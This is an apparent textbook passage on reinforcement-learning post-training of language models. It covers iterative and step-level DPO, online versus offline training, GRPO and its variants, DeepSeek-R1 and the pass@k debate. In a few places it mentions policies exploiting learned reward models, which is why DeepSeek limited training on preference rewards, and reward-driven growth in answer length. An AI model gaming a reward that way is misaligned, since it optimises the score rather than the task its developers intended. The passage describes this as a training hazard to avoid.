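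Some of the gain may also come from the judge rather than the training method. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* argues that most of the gain from reinforcement learning with AI feedback arises because the model that wrote the SFT demonstrations was weaker than the judge, and the judge's feedback makes up for the weak demonstrations. A fair test of the loop should therefore include a model trained to imitate answers written by the judge.

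### Pairs of right and wrong solutions

A program can check the answers to many mathematics problems, so a subjective judge isn't needed. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used such checks to apply DPO to reasoning in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Earlier versions of the iterative training loop had improved general conversation, but brought only small gains on reasoning tests and sometimes lowered scores.

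The researchers started from Llama 2 70B Chat and used about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. A program checked only the final answers, then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a right solution as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. The right solutions included one written by a person, in case all of the model's attempts were wrong.

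They added a second term to DPO's loss to keep the right solutions likely, much as Meta did for Llama 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen solution, divided by the solution's length in tokens. The researchers used α = 1 and β = 0.1, with the previous round's policy as the reference model.

For a correct solution with 100 tokens and a log-probability of −50, the added term starts at 0.50. It falls to 0.40 if training raises the log-probability by 10, and rises to 0.70 if training lowers it by 20.

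They repeated the procedure on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training of Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on right solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| One round of ordinary DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Round 1 with the added term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
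| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

In the first round, the added term raised the GSM8K score by 11.3 points over ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Without it, the right solutions became less likely during training on GSM8K. Starting DPO from a model already trained to imitate the right solutions didn't help, and that model scored 60.3% after DPO.

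Training the policy only to imitate right solutions made wrong ones more likely too. Hong and colleagues had seen the same effect with dialogue. The policy learned more when it was also trained to avoid wrong solutions.

Having more solutions and writing new ones both mattered. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round with newly written solutions gave 78.0%.

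The gains shrank from round to round, partly because the problems never changed. The policy also made fewer mistakes as it improved, which left fewer pairs to learn from. On the science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though the researchers raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds to get more wrong solutions.

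A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. The science questions had four options, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, and some chosen solutions probably contained faulty reasoning. Scores still improved, which suggests that the method tolerates some noise. The method requires questions with known answers, and Pang and colleagues left open whether it would work for requests with many good answers.

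### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a perfect answer check shows only that a solution failed, not where it went wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 20 tokens each, and the first mistake is in step 7. DPO gives every token the same weight, so it lowers the probability of the 120 tokens of correct reasoning along with the mistake and everything after it. Working out which tokens caused a solution to fail or succeed is called the credit assignment problem.

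Enough data partly solves this problem. If the first six steps also appear in correct solutions, the increases and decreases in their probability will partly cancel. But this takes many solutions, and a correct step that happens to appear mostly in failed attempts will still become less likely.

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares individual steps instead of whole solutions. Both responses in a pair start from the same correct steps. The rejected response is the first wrong step, and the chosen one is a correct step in its place. If $s_{<k}$ stands for the shared steps, $s_w$ for the correct next step and $s_l$ for the wrong one, the loss is

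$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

In the ten-step example, training would now lower the probability of only the 20 tokens of step 7. The shared steps belong to the prompt, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises them. They would also cancel in ordinary DPO if both solutions began with identical text, but two separate attempts at a problem rarely do.

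This extra precision requires a person or a capable model to read the solution and find the first wrong step, because a program that compares final answers can't. The correct and wrong steps may also differ by only a number or a sign. Razin and colleagues found that this kind of similarity can cause likelihood displacement, so step-level pairs may still need a term that keeps the correct step likely.

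*Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) deliberately generates wrong solutions whose errors begin at a chosen step, so the location of the mistake is known in advance. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, concludes that step-level preferences produce more faithful and interpretable reasoning than preferences based on final answers alone. It also counts Pang and colleagues' method among those that penalise incorrect steps, although that method checks only the final answer.

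### How fresh the answers need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested how often the policy needs to write new answers. They kept two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one that they trained and another, called the generator, that wrote the answers. After a fixed number of training steps, they copied the trained weights to the generator.

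Online DPO updated the model that generated the answers at every training step, while offline DPO never updated it and took all its answers from the starting model. The offline pairs were therefore also the model's own answers, but they became increasingly outdated as training went on. The researchers also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

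For mathematics, a program checked the final answers and paired a random right solution with a random wrong one. For chat, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored answers to 1,000 requests from real ChatGPT users, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. The mathematics tests were Math500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and problems held back from the training source, NuminaMath. The chat tests were AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length and judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o:

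| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
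| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly outdated answers do no harm. The standard errors on Math500 are more than a point, so the small differences between the last few methods mean little. For chat, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable. The chat dataset was much smaller, and 32 steps covered all of it.

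The experiment separates the effect of the data source from that of the loss, which most comparisons of DPO and PPO had changed together. On Math500, switching from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the switch added 29.9 points, and online DPO led GRPO by 7.9. On Arena-Hard, GRPO led online DPO by 3.9 points, still much less than the 12.2-point gap between offline and online DPO.

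Much of PPO's lead in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from training on the model's own new answers. But in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, DPO did far worse than PPO even when it trained on newly generated programs.

The mathematics comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because offline DPO used a fixed reference model while the semi-online and online versions updated theirs along with the generator. The chat comparison doesn't have this problem, since every version kept the reference model fixed. All the results come from a single starting model.

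### Side effects of online training

Higher chat scores did not mean that the model had improved overall. After online DPO on chat alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues then tried several ways to combine the two kinds of training:

| Prompts used for online DPO | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 50.4 |
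| Both, mixed together | 57.3% | 57.1 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3 |

Training on chat last erased all of the model's gains in mathematics, while training on mathematics last preserved its improvement in chat. The researchers suspect this is because the chat tests also contain mathematics and coding questions, for which a reward model is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

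Online training made chat answers longer, probably because the reward model favoured long answers. The researchers compensated by adjusting the reward for length when they chose which version of the model to keep. In mathematics, answers could become extremely short when the reference model stayed fixed. Short solutions were more often correct early in training, and the policy sometimes went on to shorten its answers too much. Updating the reference model prevented this.

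Variety also fell sharply in online mathematics training with either DPO or GRPO, as the policy concentrated its probability on fewer and fewer tokens. This is a problem for online DPO, which can't form a pair when the solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong. The researchers tried to preserve variety by rewarding it in the loss, but couldn't keep variety stable.

The SFT term that Pang and colleagues had found essential made no difference here. The right solutions didn't become much less likely in these runs, so there was little for the term to prevent. Whether DPO needs the term may therefore depend on the training recipe. Using every possible pair of right and wrong solutions, instead of one random pair per problem, didn't help either.

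### Reducing the cost of new pairs

Generating answers uses most of the compute in many online training runs. Semi-online training reduces waiting because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next 10 or 100 steps in parallel, but it still has to generate just as many answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, instead reduce the number of answers generated. Earlier methods generated answers to every prompt, scored them and kept the pairs with the largest difference in reward. This reduces the computation needed for training but not for generation. The policy may also learn little from a pair with a large difference in reward, because DPO gives the pair a weight close to zero if the policy already strongly favours the better answer.

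Their method, DOTA, selects the answer pairs that would change the policy the most. Measuring the size of the gradient directly would take a lot of computation, so DOTA estimates it from how likely the current policy is to write each answer. The estimate leaves out the reference model, which the researchers argue has little effect as long as the two models stay close. DOTA selects prompts in several rounds and generates answers for only a small part of the full prompt set.

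On models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the total computation to about a third without reducing performance across 13 tasks. The savings could be smaller for a policy that moves far from its reference model, because the estimate depends on the two staying close.

### When offline data are enough

New answers bring little benefit if the starting model already tends to write good ones, as in Tajwar and colleagues' task with an ideal length of 203 tokens. An offline dataset can also work well if its answers resemble the policy's, which a developer can arrange by having the SFT model write them once before training. In Meta's experiments, even this limited use of the model's own answers raised the Math500 score by 6.3 points.

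Fixed pairs from other models can also work. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, and the chosen answers became more likely while the rejected ones became less likely. They attribute this partly to the large differences between the two answers in each pair, which often came from models of different ability.

Outside data are most useful when the policy rarely or never produces a good answer. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 30 attempts will include a right solution only 0.3% of the time, so the loop usually has no right solution to reinforce. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, say the main strength of training on outside examples is that they can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself. Training on the model's own answers is better suited to correcting the mistakes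 it makes.

Some training loops combine the model's own answers with outside help. Pang and colleagues added human-written solutions to the model's own, and *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, describes a version of iterative DPO in which a stronger teacher model can help create the pairs. Such help matters most in the early rounds, when the policy solves few problems and so has few good answers to put in pairs.

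## GRPO and DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Pang and colleagues used a program to check the final answers in a model's solutions, then sorted the solutions into preference pairs for DPO. The result of such a check can also be used directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. This approach keeps the reinforcement learning loop that DPO removed but drops two of the four models that PPO needs. The check replaces the reward model, and the average score of several answers to the same question replaces the value network.

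DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made these two changes about a year apart. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value network, but still used a learned reward model to score answers. In January 2025, the company released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether an answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests.

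### How GRPO works

Shao and colleagues had two objections to PPO's value network. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It also has to make a prediction at every token, although the reward model normally scores only the finished response, which makes accurate predictions hard to learn. GRPO instead estimates the expected reward by having the policy answer the same question many times:

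1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt. Shao and colleagues used 64.
2. A reward model or a program scores each response, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.
5. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, using PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty.
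6. The updated policy writes the next batch of responses.

Step 3 as a formula is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in response $y_i$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,d_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

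The last term is the KL penalty. PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the objective, so it doesn't affect the advantages. For each token,

$$d_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

This is zero when the two models give the token the same probability. It is 0.19 if the policy has doubled the probability and 0.31 if the policy has halved it. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy equals the KL divergence.

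Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows the other possibilities:

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
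|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The rarer result gets the larger advantage, positive or negative, so one right answer to a hard question has a strong effect, as does one wrong answer to an easy question. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

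*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance of such a "silent" group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of answering correctly. On hard questions, most small groups are silent:

| Chance of a correct answer | 2 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
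| 1% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT, using about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test, although the training questions were all in English. Much of the model's skill came from earlier stages, since the base model scored 36.2% on MATH after pretraining on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text.

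DeepSeekMath also tested scoring each step of a solution instead of only the whole. This worked better on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it required a reward model that could judge individual steps.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in Nature, describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The training used no SFT. The model was prompted to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

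The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. To score accuracy, DeepSeek compared the model's final answer with the known one or ran its code on test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. DeepSeek excluded proofs from its mathematics data because they are hard to check with a program.

At each training step, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Training lasted 10,400 steps, with β = 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are all whole numbers. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. Both 77.9% and 86.7% were well above the average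 human competitor's score.

Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward included no term for length. The policy increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

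DeepSeek said it left out SFT because human solutions often omit reflection and verification, so imitating them might stop the model from finding better ways to reason. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them during long training, and retraining them would have taken more computation. It chose GRPO over PPO partly because PPO's value network needs extra memory. It also argued that long reasoning makes it even harder for that network to predict the final reward from a partial response, since the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. Its third reason was that PPO applies a KL penalty at every token, so longer responses can accumulate larger penalties, which may keep the policy from learning to reason for longer.

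DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, a common default, but came close with λ = 1. This setting controls how much the advantages rely on the value network's later predictions. With λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value network's prediction at that token. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GRPO reaches higher accuracy than a well-tuned PPO, but GRPO needed less memory and less tuning.

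### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use as an assistant. Its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of reasoning examples in a conversational style. R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, and human annotators and another model rewrote them.
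2. GRPO on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly solutions from the second stage's model that had passed a check, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. GRPO on a mixture of tasks, with checks for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

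| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The four stages improved on R1-Zero by less than two points in competition mathematics. R1-Zero still scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with 75.8% against R1's 71.5%. The largest gains were in conversation and following instructions.

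R1's training therefore still used human-style preferences. DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward model from 66,000 preference pairs. Another model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The policy trained on these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead it to exploit the reward model. The final stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.5 points, though some of this gain may have arisen because the model that judged the training pairs and the one that judged the test tended to favour similar responses.

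### Why wrong answers grew longer

GRPO's formula penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so growing responses are not necessarily a sign of more careful reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced this to the division by $|y_i|$, which spreads each response's advantage over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. For correct answers, the division favours short ones.

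*RL in Name Only* (2025) reports the same bias. It used a simpler training method than GRPO and found that models that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from correct ones, which supports the explanation. Liu and colleagues also found that several popular implementations of PPO divide by length, although PPO's original objective doesn't.

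Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division by length. In their tests, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer, and accuracy did not fall. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the change when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the four-answer example become +0.75 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues argue that this division gives too much weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because their rewards vary little. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* makes the effect precise. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct and length and clipping play no part, a GRPO step on the question is

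$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\big)$$

Here $\bar s_{+}$ is the average gradient of the correct answers' log-probabilities and $\bar s_{-}$ is that of the wrong ones. The fraction is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, the standard deviation appears squared:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.059 |
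| 8 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Both methods give most weight to the question that the policy solves half the time. It counts about twice as much as the hard question in GRPO and about four times as much in Dr. GRPO. Whether GRPO's weighting is a fault depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% is worth as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, which makes the first rise about four times as valuable. Someone who wants the policy to make progress on hard questions might prefer GRPO's weighting.

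Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. The run took 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so university groups could do research on this kind of training, as they could with DPO.

### Clipping and wasted groups

GRPO uses the same clip as PPO, which limits probability increases most for rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to about 1.2% before the gradient vanishes, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. The policy is therefore slow to learn to use rare tokens, such as a "wait" that starts a useful correction.

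DAPO, a variant from 2025, sets separate limits for increases and decreases, so developers can raise the upper limit without also allowing larger decreases. Its objective, as given in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), differs from GRPO's in three other ways. First, it has no KL penalty, which leaves the policy freer to explore. Second, it uses only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and DAPO keeps sampling until it has enough of them to fill the batch. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong therefore don't weaken the update, although the policy still has to generate them. Third, it divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each response's own length. If a group has a correct answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000, every token has a weight of 1/1,100, so tokens in the wrong answer no longer count for less because it is longer. According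 to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), this averaging makes training more stable and has become the standard GRPO loss in common software such as Hugging Face's TRL.

GSPO, from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), deals with a mismatch in how GRPO handles slightly outdated answers. The reward applies to a whole response, but GRPO computes a separate ratio for every token, and these ratios can be noisy. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

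$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a correct two-token response has token ratios of 1.5 and 0.8. With ε = 0.2, GRPO clips the first token out of the update and keeps raising the probability of the second. GSPO's ratio is √(1.5 × 0.8), about 1.10, so the same clip would leave both tokens in the update. If that ratio were above the limit of 1.2, both tokens would drop out.

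CISPO, which Lambert expands as clipped importance sampling policy optimisation, keeps a separate ratio for each token but caps it and uses it as a fixed weight on the token's gradient. If a token in a correct answer has a ratio of 1.5 and the limit is 1.2, it has no gradient in GRPO, but in CISPO it still contributes with a weight of 1.2. Rare but useful tokens therefore keep influencing the policy after their probability has risen.

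In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek had addressed the same problem more bluntly by setting ε to 10, so a token in a correct answer could become 11 times as probable before the clip took effect. The company reported that a low ε removed the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one could make training unstable.

These repairs have had clearer effects on stability and length than on accuracy. In one comparison from *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), the first-attempt score was 76.5% with GRPO and 77.2% with Dr. GRPO, and both reached 95.0% with 256 attempts.

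### Refinements in 2026

Much of the work published in 2026 keeps GRPO's group comparison and changes how many answers each question gets or how much each question counts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes one question that the policy solves on its second attempt and another that it solves only on its tenth. With eight attempts each, the first question gets more than it needs, while the second gets only wrong answers and so provides no training signal. The paper's method moves attempts from easy questions to hard ones.

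A group's average can also be a poor measure of how hard a question is. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers have an average success rate of about 15%, because groups with no successes drop out. This makes a correct answer look less unusual than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that the group average is a biased baseline and adds a correction.

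*F-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to what the policy already does well, so that the policy doesn't lose rare correct solutions. With Qwen2.5-7B, first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only slightly, from 15.0% to 15.9%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 29.0% to 34.6%.

Yao and colleagues question the standard explanation of GRPO in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, where they re-examine what the probability ratios and the clip contribute. For training on answers from an outdated policy, they recommend limiting the size of policy updates and deliberately choosing which answers to train on.

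### How close GRPO is to DPO

With two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. Leaving out the length division, the clip and the KL penalty, the update follows

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The bracket is the same as in DPO's gradient, so both methods raise the log-probability of the better answer and lower that of the worse one. This also holds for larger groups, because the average correct gradient minus the average incorrect one equals the average difference over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the two methods' gradients differ only in the positive weights they give to the pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar result with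 clipping included.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this relationship in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. Because DPO works with pairs, they tried GRPO with only two answers per question. They report that it performed as well as GRPO with 16, while generating one eighth as many answers and cutting training time by more than 70%. Researchers had assumed that GRPO needed large groups to estimate the average reward accurately.

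The weights in the earlier formula make this plausible for questions of medium difficulty. If the policy is right half the time, half of all pairs produce no update, but the average weight across all pairs is still 0.25, compared with 0.48 for a group of 16. A pair therefore provides about half as strong an update from an eighth of the generated text. At a success rate of 5%, nine pairs in ten produce no update, and the average update is less than a third as strong as that from a group of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends pairs mainly for questions that the policy solves 30–70% of the time.

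Other experiments give small groups less support. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), training with pairs fluctuated sharply, though a stronger KL penalty could reduce the fluctuations. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on models with 7 billion parameters and found that small groups were better when compute was scarce and large ones when it was plentiful. *GroupDPO* (2026) extends the DPO loss to groups, and its results improved as the group grew from two to eight and then levelled off.

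GRPO resembles DPO but weights pairs differently and uses different data. DPO's weight for a pair shrinks as its margin grows, whereas GRPO gives a mixed pair, with one correct and one incorrect answer, advantages of +1 and −1 no matter how far the policy has moved. GRPO's updates fade when the policy answers correctly nearly every time, because it then produces few mixed pairs. GRPO also needs new answers from a recent policy, while DPO can use a fixed dataset. DPO can learn that one correct explanation is clearer than another, but GRPO with a correctness check gives both the same reward.

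*ReNCE* (2026) objects that the framework of Wu and colleagues is too broad to be informative, because it would cover any method that pushes the policy towards good results and away from bad ones. The paper also considers it unclear whether online DPO or GRPO works better, partly because the models in Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison had modest mathematics scores.

Because GRPO and DPO share this direction, likelihood displacement could also occur in GRPO. GRPO is more likely to correct it, though, because the policy keeps generating new answers and the check keeps scoring them.

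GRPO with verifiable rewards can also need fewer models than DPO. R1-Zero's training used only the policy and the reference model, as DPO does, and Liu and colleagues removed the reference model. They argued that the KL penalty mainly keeps the policy close to text that a learned reward model can judge reliably, and an answer check doesn't have this limitation.

### Does the training add new abilities?

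Shao and colleagues sampled many answers to each question from their first GRPO model and found that the most common answer was correct more often than before training. But the share of questions for which at least one answer was correct did not increase. They suggested that reinforcement learning had made correct answers the model could already produce more likely, without improving its fundamental abilities.

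Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea on a wide range of models and tasks. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. The following made-up example shows how training can improve accuracy on the first attempt but reduce it over many:

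| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

In GRPO, a group whose answers all receive the same reward provides no training signal, which helps explain how this could happen. At a 2% success rate, 72% of groups of 16 answers to problem B contain no correct answer, so B rarely contributes to training. Meanwhile, updates from problem A change the same parameters and can make correct solutions to B even rarer.

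Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every mathematics benchmark they tried. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results.

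With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same overall pattern. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve, which suggests that the measure can detect new abilities.

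Other findings also suggest that much of the ability was already there. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it wrote words such as "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. In R1-Zero, responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. They found that some apparent gains may come from a poor starting prompt. One Qwen model averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own prompt format and 0.0% with the format used for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning that starts with an unsuitable format can raise the score a great deal just by restoring what the model could already do. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable check and enough computation bring it out.

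However, counting a problem as solved after one success in 128 attempts sets a low bar for ability. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the one correct solution, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time can do something useful that its base model can't. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would include a correct solution, but they reply that their base models already succeed at realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024. Any cut-off is still partly a matter of choice.

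The loss of rare solutions may also be a fault of particular training methods. *F-GRPO*'s gains were largest when the model had many attempts at a problem, and *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* raised pass@256 from 92.5% to 97.5% in one test by changing the advantages. Both results are improvements over ordinary GRPO, so they don't show that the trained models can solve problems their base models can't.

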